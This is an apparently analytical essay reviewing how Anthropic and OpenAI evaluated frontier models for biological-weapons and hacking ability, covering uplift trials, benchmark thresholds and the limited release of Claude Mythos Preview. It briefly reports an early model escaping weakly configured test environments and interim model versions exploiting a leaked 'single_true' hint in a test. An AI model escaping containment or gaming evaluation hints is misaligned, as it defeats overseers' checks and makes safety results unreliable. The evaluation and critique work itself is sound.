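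OpenAI's own framework supports Kaplan's argument. In 2025, OpenAI justified its faster testing schedule by saying that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. Reinforcement learning drives much of that progress, and it can make a model far better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone would not restrict these gains and would give developers a reason to pursue them. Perplexity also cannot show whether a model can build an exploit or help with a weapon. Developers could still treat a sharp fall in perplexity as a sign that comparisons with older models may no longer hold and that a full assessment is due.

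## From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos 5.1: biological and chemical weapons tests

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. All its earlier models had run under the less strict ASL-2 Standard.

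According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company prepared the new standard in advance. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed it, but Anthropic expected that a model might soon. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded the weights against opportunistic thieves. Under ASL-3, it used classifiers and more than 100 security controls to try to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. The new protections against misuse were narrow, targeting long chains of help with a weapon rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also said that it might remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

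Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial in which Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while two others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The plans scored an average of 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2, and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

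Because the internet group averaged 25%, even perfect plans would have shown an uplift of only four times. The averages also had margins of error of more than ten percentage points. The participants only wrote plans, which is weak evidence of whether they could have carried them out.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although the company had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

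Both decisions lasted. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it applied the same kind of protections, partly because the model was generally more capable than predecessors it had "conservatively treated" as dangerous. A precaution taken under uncertainty in 2025 had become the starting point for later models, and sixteen months of further testing had not produced a firm finding. This is a defensible way to handle a doubtful case, but the protections on today's models are not evidence that anyone has shown them to be necessary.

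### Two levels of danger

Anthropic and OpenAI now test for two levels of ability. The lower level concerns weapons that already exist. Under Anthropic's definition, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level is similar and covers models that can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats.

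The upper level concerns new weapons. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes a model that can substitute for the rare expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them, so that a well-resourced team could do the work without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

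| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's term | CB-1 | CB-2 |
| OpenAI's term | High | Critical |
| Who would gain | People with basic training | Experts and well-resourced teams |
| What the automated tests measure | Practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | Prediction and design with unpublished data |
| Judgement in September 2026 | Treated as reached, as a precaution | Not reached |

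The tests differ because novices and experts lack different things. OpenAI supposes that a lack of laboratory skill is the main thing holding novices back, especially a lack of tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and seldom write down. Expert teams already have those skills, but OpenAI thinks a shortage of creative ideas and the difficulty of designing something new might limit them. A model could therefore do very well on questions about failed experiments and still add little to what a team of specialists can do.

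### Help with known weapons

Both companies use the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI's version has 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one, so random guessing on a four-statement question would succeed about one time in 16. This strict marking helps explain why 36 expert virologists averaged only 22.1%.

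Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, more than two and a half times the expert mean of 0.221, which Anthropic uses as its benchmark. OpenAI uses a higher benchmark of 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Astra scored 55.78%, and both models exceeded both benchmarks.

The test is much less useful for ranking recent models. Anthropic recently changed how it runs the test to suit the settings of newer models. With the change, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic reasonably does not regard these differences as meaningful, so the test cannot show which model is stronger in virology.

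Anthropic also sets two long virology tasks, which it developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. The model works as an agent and must plan a complex project from beginning to end. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other, both above the 0.80 mark past which Anthropic considers a score notable. A third kind of test measures whether a model can get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten targets, but even Anthropic's "low concern" level requires success on all ten. Anthropic concluded from the full set of tests that the model may have crossed CB-1.

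OpenAI uses four tests for its High level, all of them sets of questions that it can compare with the answers of human experts.

| Test of Astra | Questions | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
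| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests. It passed the virology test and TroubleshootingBench even with refusals marked as wrong, and failed ProtocolQA even with refusals marked as right. The outcome depended on how refusals were marked only on the 60-question test.

To reach that test's threshold of 48 correct answers, Astra would have needed to correctly answer 10 of the 16 questions it declined. Each question has four options, so guessing randomly on those 16 would have added about 4 correct answers to its 38, bringing the total to about 42, or 70%. If Astra had done as well on the declined questions as on those it answered, it would have scored roughly 86%, the same figure SecureBio's method gives.

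Astra's knowledge was therefore probably above the threshold, unless the questions it declined were also much harder for it than the rest. That is possible, because a model is more likely to decline the most sensitive questions. The adjustment also matters when comparing models. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in adjusted scores to its safety training, so most of those jumps do not reflect new ability in biology.

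ProtocolQA was the one test that Astra failed, although human experts found it easier than TroubleshootingBench. ProtocolQA introduces glaring errors into published laboratory protocols and asks how to fix them. TroubleshootingBench uses subtler errors and unpublished protocols that scientists have personally worked with. The 80th-percentile expert score was 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. Astra's own scores on the two tests were fairly close, and slightly higher on TroubleshootingBench. Whether it passed therefore depended more on the human scores it was compared with than on the difference between its own scores.

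The human comparison groups are also small. OpenAI tested 19 scientists on ProtocolQA and 12 on TroubleshootingBench. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on the two or three best scores, and a different group could have moved the threshold by several points. This matters little for Astra, which scored 12 points above the TroubleshootingBench threshold before any adjustment, but it would matter for a model near the threshold.

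### What SecureBio found

SecureBio also tested pre-release versions of Astra with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, excluding refused questions, and 57.7% on a second version of the test. Both were the highest scores SecureBio had seen. On a test about human pathogens, Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (65.9% against 66.5%), and on another knowledge test it did worse (61.6% against 67.6%).

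The gains were clearer on agent tasks. SecureBio asked the models to rebuild published AI models for biology from the papers describing them. A helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks. Astra was also the first model in SecureBio's tests to produce usable protein designs within the limits on time and computing power. Sol and Astra would have looked similar on question sets alone, which is a good reason to give outside testers time to run agent tasks.

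On SecureBio's harder test of evading DNA screening, the helpful-only versions of Astra and Sol scored almost the same, at 0.728 and 0.726. But one of Astra's responses was the first SecureBio had seen receive full credit on both grading criteria. SecureBio's experts then found possible problems with the response's efficiency and reliability, and could not say whether it would work in practice.

SecureBio tested Astra directly and also helped write tests that both companies run themselves. This makes results easier to compare across developers, but a weakness in SecureBio's tests would affect the evidence on several companies' models at once.

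### Replacing rare experts

For CB-2, Anthropic uses two automated tests made with Dyno Therapeutics, which designs delivery vehicles for gene therapy. The data are unpublished, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. In one test, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the values for sequences it has not seen, and proposes new ones with high values. Since 2018, Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field.

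Anthropic uses the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best participant as its two benchmarks. Averaged over eight attempts, Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark in both prediction and design, and it also beat the 90th-percentile human in prediction. One attempt beat the best human predictor. Anthropic concluded that the model matches top performers in the US labour market on this kind of task. Unlike earlier models, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic let it study eight graded reports by an earlier Claude model.

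In the other test, the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus shell will assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1 had to use reasoning alone, and it passed by beating ESM-2, a freely available AI model trained on proteins.

Mythos 5.1 therefore met at least one benchmark of notable capability on each of the CB-2 tests, but Anthropic found that it had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient, so it based this finding mainly on reports from people who had worked with the model.

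Expert reports on Mythos 5.1 were mixed. Experts found it very strong at high-level planning and very reliable for reviewing literature, and they rated the scenarios they developed with it as largely feasible. But none gave it a 4, the grade for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Biology red-teamers who had worked with both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated 5.1 no higher, and some rated it lower, although it scored modestly higher on the automated tests. Anthropic also asked its science fellows to attempt a dangerous design with the model. The model contributed a good deal, but the fellows had to draw on their own expertise to get useful answers, and reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible.

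Anthropic considers several of the model's weaknesses disqualifying. The model seldom produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and it tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it. It accepted the user's framing of a problem even when that framing was poor. Its plans were optimistic, and some of the figures it gave confidently were guesses. It almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had concluded. People carried such errors forward unless they knew the field well enough to catch them.

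This last observation is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, because a tool whose mistakes only an expert can find does not remove the need for an expert. The argument is weaker for a team that already has competent, if not world-leading, specialists who can catch most of the mistakes. Developers also work hard to remove some of the listed faults, such as overconfidence, for ordinary customers. Anthropic says that better prompting and supporting software already reduce some of the faults, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge persist.

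The finding had become harder to reach even before Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called its conclusion on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The finding was still negative only because CB-2 now requires a model to substitute for scarce experts, and significant help falls short of that. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had updated the threshold for new weapons since its previous such report. The evidence is close enough to the threshold that its wording matters about as much as the test scores.

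Anthropic again hedged by giving Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider restrictions on sensitive biology research than it gave weaker models, including Opus 5, without applying the CB-2 label. The extra restrictions make a mistaken finding less dangerous, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell what the label would have changed.

MCNAIR reviewed the finding in a post on the forum LessWrong and pointed out how much it depends on tests run by people. MCNAIR called for new automated CB-2 tests and an independent assessment. The independent assessment seems more urgent. Another automated test would help, but Mythos 5.1 did well on the existing ones and Anthropic discounted the results for reasons that would also apply to many new tests. Independent experts with access to the model could check the judgement on which the decision rests.

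### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released the next version on 9 November 2026, again as a public Fable and a restricted Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Anthropic found that this model, too, was below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which 32 participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Fifteen eight-hour days is seven and a half times as long as the participants had. Twenty-seven of them said they could not have finished in time without the model.

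No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but poor at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details were important. Mythos 5.1 has much the same faults. The estimate of time saved comes from graders' opinions, since no comparison group did the work without the model.

Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews system cards, agrees with the decision on CB-2 but objects that nobody knows what result would have changed it. He doubts that a method built on small comparisons with the last model would catch a sudden advance before it happened. Anthropic has said which weaknesses disqualify the model, so a positive finding would presumably include red-teamers reporting new ideas that they lacked themselves and a feasibility score much higher than 3. But the criticism is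 fair, because Anthropic has not committed to a number, and if models improve gradually, there is no obvious point at which it should change its answer.

### Retired tests and thresholds set by survey

OpenAI has set numerical thresholds for its Critical level, but it is hard to know whether they are the right ones. It used four tests for Astra, three of them new. All four are based on laboratory measurements, and Astra scored below the indicative threshold on each.

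| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of altered virus shells | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| Effect of changes to a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Entry of viruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | not compared here |

The figures for Astra are the better of its ordinary and helpful-only results. Astra came closest to the threshold on virus shells, where it did no better than Sol.

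That test also uses material from Dyno, and its result can depend heavily on where a company sets the threshold. ESM-2, a freely available protein model, scores 0.288 on OpenAI's version. Astra scored nearly twice as much but was still below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600. Anthropic considers a model's ability notable if it beats ESM-2. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, because OpenAI supplies 5,000 labelled examples and Anthropic's main version supplies none. But Astra would have passed OpenAI's test if OpenAI had used Anthropic's standard.

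Either standard could be reasonable, because the companies use the results differently. Anthropic sets a low threshold and then asks experts whether passing it means anything, while OpenAI sets a high one and gives weight to Astra's failure to reach it. OpenAI's approach therefore depends critically on where the threshold is set, which OpenAI acknowledges is difficult to decide.

To set thresholds for the three new tests, OpenAI relied partly on its survey of 14 outside experts, and for viral evolution also on a statistical baseline. Experts can say what score would impress them, but it is far harder to say what score would mean that a model could help create a new weapon, because there are no past cases that show the link. These thresholds rest largely on judgement, unlike the High thresholds, which OpenAI ties to measured human scores. OpenAI expects to change both the thresholds and the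 methods.

Two older Critical tests, which OpenAI has now retired, show how such tests can go wrong. OpenAI had surveyed 20 experts to help set their thresholds. In one test, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The threshold was 30%, and Astra scored 0.0%, down from 7.6% for Sol. Exactly one candidate was always correct, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. If naming that candidate earned credit, random guessing would have scored about 20%. Astra's zero therefore probably reflects how it approached the task more than what it knew about proteins.

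OpenAI found a different fault when it read the records of the runs. Some interim versions of the model had worked out that only one answer was correct, because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". A score could therefore have been high because of a leaked hint or low because of a misunderstanding, and a survey of experts could not have corrected for either.

In the other retired test, the model designed DNA sequences meant to bind strongly to certain proteins. Its designs had to beat those of a free design program 90% of the time, and Astra's did so 11.27% of the time. An AI model that predicts binding scored the designs, and OpenAI feared it would become hard to tell a real advance in biology from skill at matching that model's errors. OpenAI now prefers tests it can score against real experiments.

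Anthropic plans to retire its DNA-screening test for a similar reason. The automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not, so the company doubts that a high score means a design would work. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they may be saturated. If it does, it will lose two of the three tests on which Astra exceeded the High threshold, leaving fewer familiar measurements for comparing later models.

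### Do written tests predict laboratory success?

All these automated tests take place on a computer. Critics have long objected that making a weapon takes physical skill, and that a model's written answers may not be much help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. If so, a model that outscores experts could be much less dangerous than its scores suggest.

The best evidence for the objection comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Earlier laboratory studies, including one by Anthropic, were either short or involved ten people or fewer. In this trial, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025.

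The researchers assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. After four hours of training in using such models, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goals but gave no instructions and no advice on materials. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

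Five people in the internet group finished (6.6%), compared with four in the AI group (5.2%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. On these figures, access to AI did not help novices finish.

The trial is less conclusive than its headline result suggests. So few people succeeded that only a large effect could have been detected. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level in the researchers' test. Their confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. This rules out a dramatic improvement in completing the core tasks but is compatible with a doubling.

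Measures of partial progress favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that the AI group was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

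The participants' behaviour helps explain why the gain was small. Hong and colleagues found that people could get usable instructions for routine work but struggled with a task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, which the models often got wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right materials about as often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

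Another result, published in the same month, shows how large the gap between written and physical work can be. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on written and programming tasks in biology from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times. The only exception was a long virology task, in which people with AI did no better than those without (0.534 with AI, 0.582 without). The researchers suspect that this was because everyone had been given the key scientific paper and didn't need to search for it. If they are right, part of the benefit of AI lies in finding the right source.

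Together, the two studies support the objection for models of mid-2025. People with AI could answer far more questions and still do little better in the lab. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent date from the same months, so the finding is directly relevant to the precautions taken for them. The danger that Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out was probably smaller than the written tests suggested, at least for untrained people working alone.

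The tests can still be useful, and the protections may still have been justified. Although a high score on a written test is poor evidence that a novice would succeed, a low score would be good evidence that a model could offer little help. The laboratory result also applies only to the models available at the time. One obstacle was that those models recommended wrong sequences and materials, and models have since improved at that kind of analysis. Nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks within eight weeks, five of them without AI. They had a well-stocked laboratory, which most people do not. But when some untrained people can already succeed, even a modest increase in their number matters if the harm is large enough.

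The developers allow for the objection in their own assessments. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion that Astra should count as High. Anthropic says its automated tests may not reflect how people use models in real research, and that even experienced scientists find it hard to get the most out of the models. Anthropic has also run uplift trials on newer models, including two in biology on Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. None of this replaces a trial like Active Site's with current models. The sessions alone took eight weeks in that trial, and Mythos 5.2 followed Mythos 5.1 after only ten weeks. By the time researchers have recruited participants, run the sessions and analysed the results, the model they tested is likely to be out of date, and the developer has already had to decide on its successor.

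## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: general release withheld because of hacking ability

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview and announced that it would not release the model to the public. It had never published a system card for a model it was holding back. Anthropic's 2025 precautions concerned biology, where good written answers may not help a novice in a laboratory. Tests of hacking ability are less uncertain, because testers can check whether an exploit works on real software.

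### What Anthropic's tests found

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws, but *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts its usual success rate at building exploits close to zero. Mythos Preview was better at both, but the gain in building exploits was far larger.

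| Test | What the model must do | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | Reproduce a known flaw from a short description | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Build a working exploit from known crashes | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Open-source crash test, about 7,000 starting points | Take full control of a program, the top of five tiers | 0 | 10 |

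Anthropic ran the Firefox test on the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other defences that protect real users. Almost all of the 181 successful runs relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could exploit four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

Mythos Preview had saturated most of the older tests. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, it solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, on all ten tries. Anthropic therefore had it search real software for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. The model could not have found such flaws by recalling them from its training data.

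Carlini and colleagues report that the model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. That anecdote is directly relevant to uplift, but Anthropic did not run a trial with a comparison group to measure it.

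According to Carlini and colleagues, the model's hacking ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic had not specifically trained it to hack. Developers therefore need to test general-purpose models for hacking ability, as well as models built for security work.

An outside tester, whom Anthropic does not name, reported that an early version of the model could escape test environments with known weaknesses, but that the model found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date.

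### A decision outside the policy

Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that withholding the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect five days earlier. Like the current version, it had no threshold for hacking, so no result on a hacking test could have triggered a restriction under it.

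Anthropic assessed the model against the existing thresholds and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It expected the risk from new biological and chemical weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The policy alone would therefore have allowed Anthropic to release Mythos Preview generally, with its usual protections for biology. Anthropic withheld general release under a freedom it had just made explicit in version 3.1 of the policy. In its notes on that revision, Anthropic explains that it may pause development or take similar steps whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require them.

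Anthropic did more than its policy had promised, which counts in its favour. But the case also shows that release decisions can be only loosely tied to thresholds. Anthropic had never said what hacking result would make it withhold a model, so nobody could have held it to a commitment if it had released this one. The decision also did not bind it for the next model. OpenAI and Google had both defined levels for hacking, so they would at least have had a rule to apply.

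The policy did require Anthropic to publish a separate risk analysis once it publicly deployed Mythos Preview, which was significantly more capable than its earlier models. Anthropic did so in the card on 7 April. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was too late, because partners already had access. Anthropic confirms that many partners had used the model for several weeks. Anthropic would have a good answer if partner access did not count as public deployment. But the April launch was also restricted to partners, and Anthropic treated it as a release that triggered the duty, so the earlier access is hard to distinguish.

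### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave defenders access to the model. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and several security companies. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

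Anthropic limited the release because it expected other developers to have similar models soon, perhaps without adequate protections, and wanted defenders to use the time before then to fix their software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons for the decision.

The partners' version had weaker technical barriers than a public model would. Classifiers checked for three kinds of activity: uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms; risky work with some legitimate uses, such as building exploits; and common work with some potential for harm, such as looking for flaws. Anthropic did not block any of these, because doing so would have stopped the defenders too. It relied on vetting the organisations and monitoring what they did. For a public release, it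 planned to block the first kind entirely and the second in many or most cases, and to test the new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

### The UK institute's evaluation

The most useful independent evidence comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It covers two kinds of task. One is capture-the-flag, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, averaged over five runs. No model could complete any of these expert-level tasks before April 2025.

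The other kind of task is a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker has to link many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

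With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 30% rate would be serious if an attacker could keep trying, since five independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

AISI's ranges had no defenders and lacked the defensive software that companies often use, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached the cap, so an attacker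 who could afford more tokens could expect better results.

Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems on the way, so the failure is weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial controls.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this newer version as the one that Glasswing partners had received on 7 April, so AISI's first evaluation had understated the abilities of the model already in use. Outside testers often work on an early version because they need time before the launch, and in this case the early version failed a test that the newer one completed.

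AISI also estimates the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would take, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview exceeded both trends, but AISI cannot tell by how much, because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and the model solved all six every time.

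### How large was the jump?

At the end of April, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that gave sceptics a rival model to point to. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on expert-level tasks, at 71.4% to 68.6%. That gap means little, because AISI's two published figures for Mythos Preview, 73% and 68.6%, differ by more than the two models' scores do.

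These comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview. In AISI's May figures, GPT-5.5 succeeded on The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. That gap alone is weak evidence of a real difference, because two models that both had a true success rate of 45% would show a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time.

Epoch AI's review, published on 11 June, is more informative because it pools about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index, using a version of the method behind its general capabilities index. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit building. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain, but both intervals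 lie above the trend. Epoch AI concludes that the advance in building exploits was real and that some early comparisons did not show it because they used the older version or nearly saturated tests.

Epoch AI found the evidence on finding flaws much less clear, partly because no unsaturated benchmark measured this skill. The sceptics' case is strongest on this point. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, heavily audited software that moves data across the internet, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

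The AISLE result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a small model that can recognise a published flaw might still have missed it in a large program or reported it among many false alarms. The curl result is better evidence, but it comes from a single project that other AI tools had reportedly already searched, so there may have been little left to find.

Anthropic's evidence is mostly about the number of flaws found. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May.

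A sharp rise in spending could explain much of this. Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million of free usage, and the partners might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on an older model. The Mozilla comparison is the most persuasive because it involves the same organisation and browser, but the effort may still have differed. A fair test would give both models the same budget and the same code.

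Reviewers' checks support the more modest claim that most of the model's findings are genuine. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be of high or critical severity. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two samples are not strictly comparable, but the larger one suggests that the model overrates severity more often than the April figure implied.

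I would put the balance roughly where Epoch AI does, and it matters for the release decision.

If Mythos Preview's advance was mainly in building exploits, Anthropic withheld the skill that attackers need most, while defenders could still find flaws with models already on sale. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start with Opus 4.6. Those defenders were less able, though, to confirm that a flaw was real by building a working exploit. Epoch AI thinks such confirmation partly explains why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, which saves human reviewers a great deal of time.

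### What the restriction gained and cost

Withholding general release mainly gained time. According to Axios, Anthropic estimated in April that rivals would need another 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. GPT-5.5 came close on some tests within weeks, though OpenAI also put strict protections on the public version and gave a less restricted one only to vetted defenders. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

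The extra time helps only if people use it to repair software, and repairs were slow. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of every severity, or about 6%. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. The figures are early, since maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches. But they suggest that more people to check reports and write fixes would have helped more than a longer head start.

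Access was also very unequal. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to roughly 200. But it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Choosing widely used software spreads the benefit to everyone who installs a patch, but it does not help a hospital or small firm with flaws in its own systems. Anthropic also did not decide who got access entirely on its own. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged the company not to widen access, on national security grounds.

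The restriction also made Anthropic's claims hard to check. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of documents it was keeping secret. When it releases a document, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company had it in April. This guards against invented examples, but the hashes cover only the few flaws Anthropic chose to include, so they cannot confirm a total in the thousands.

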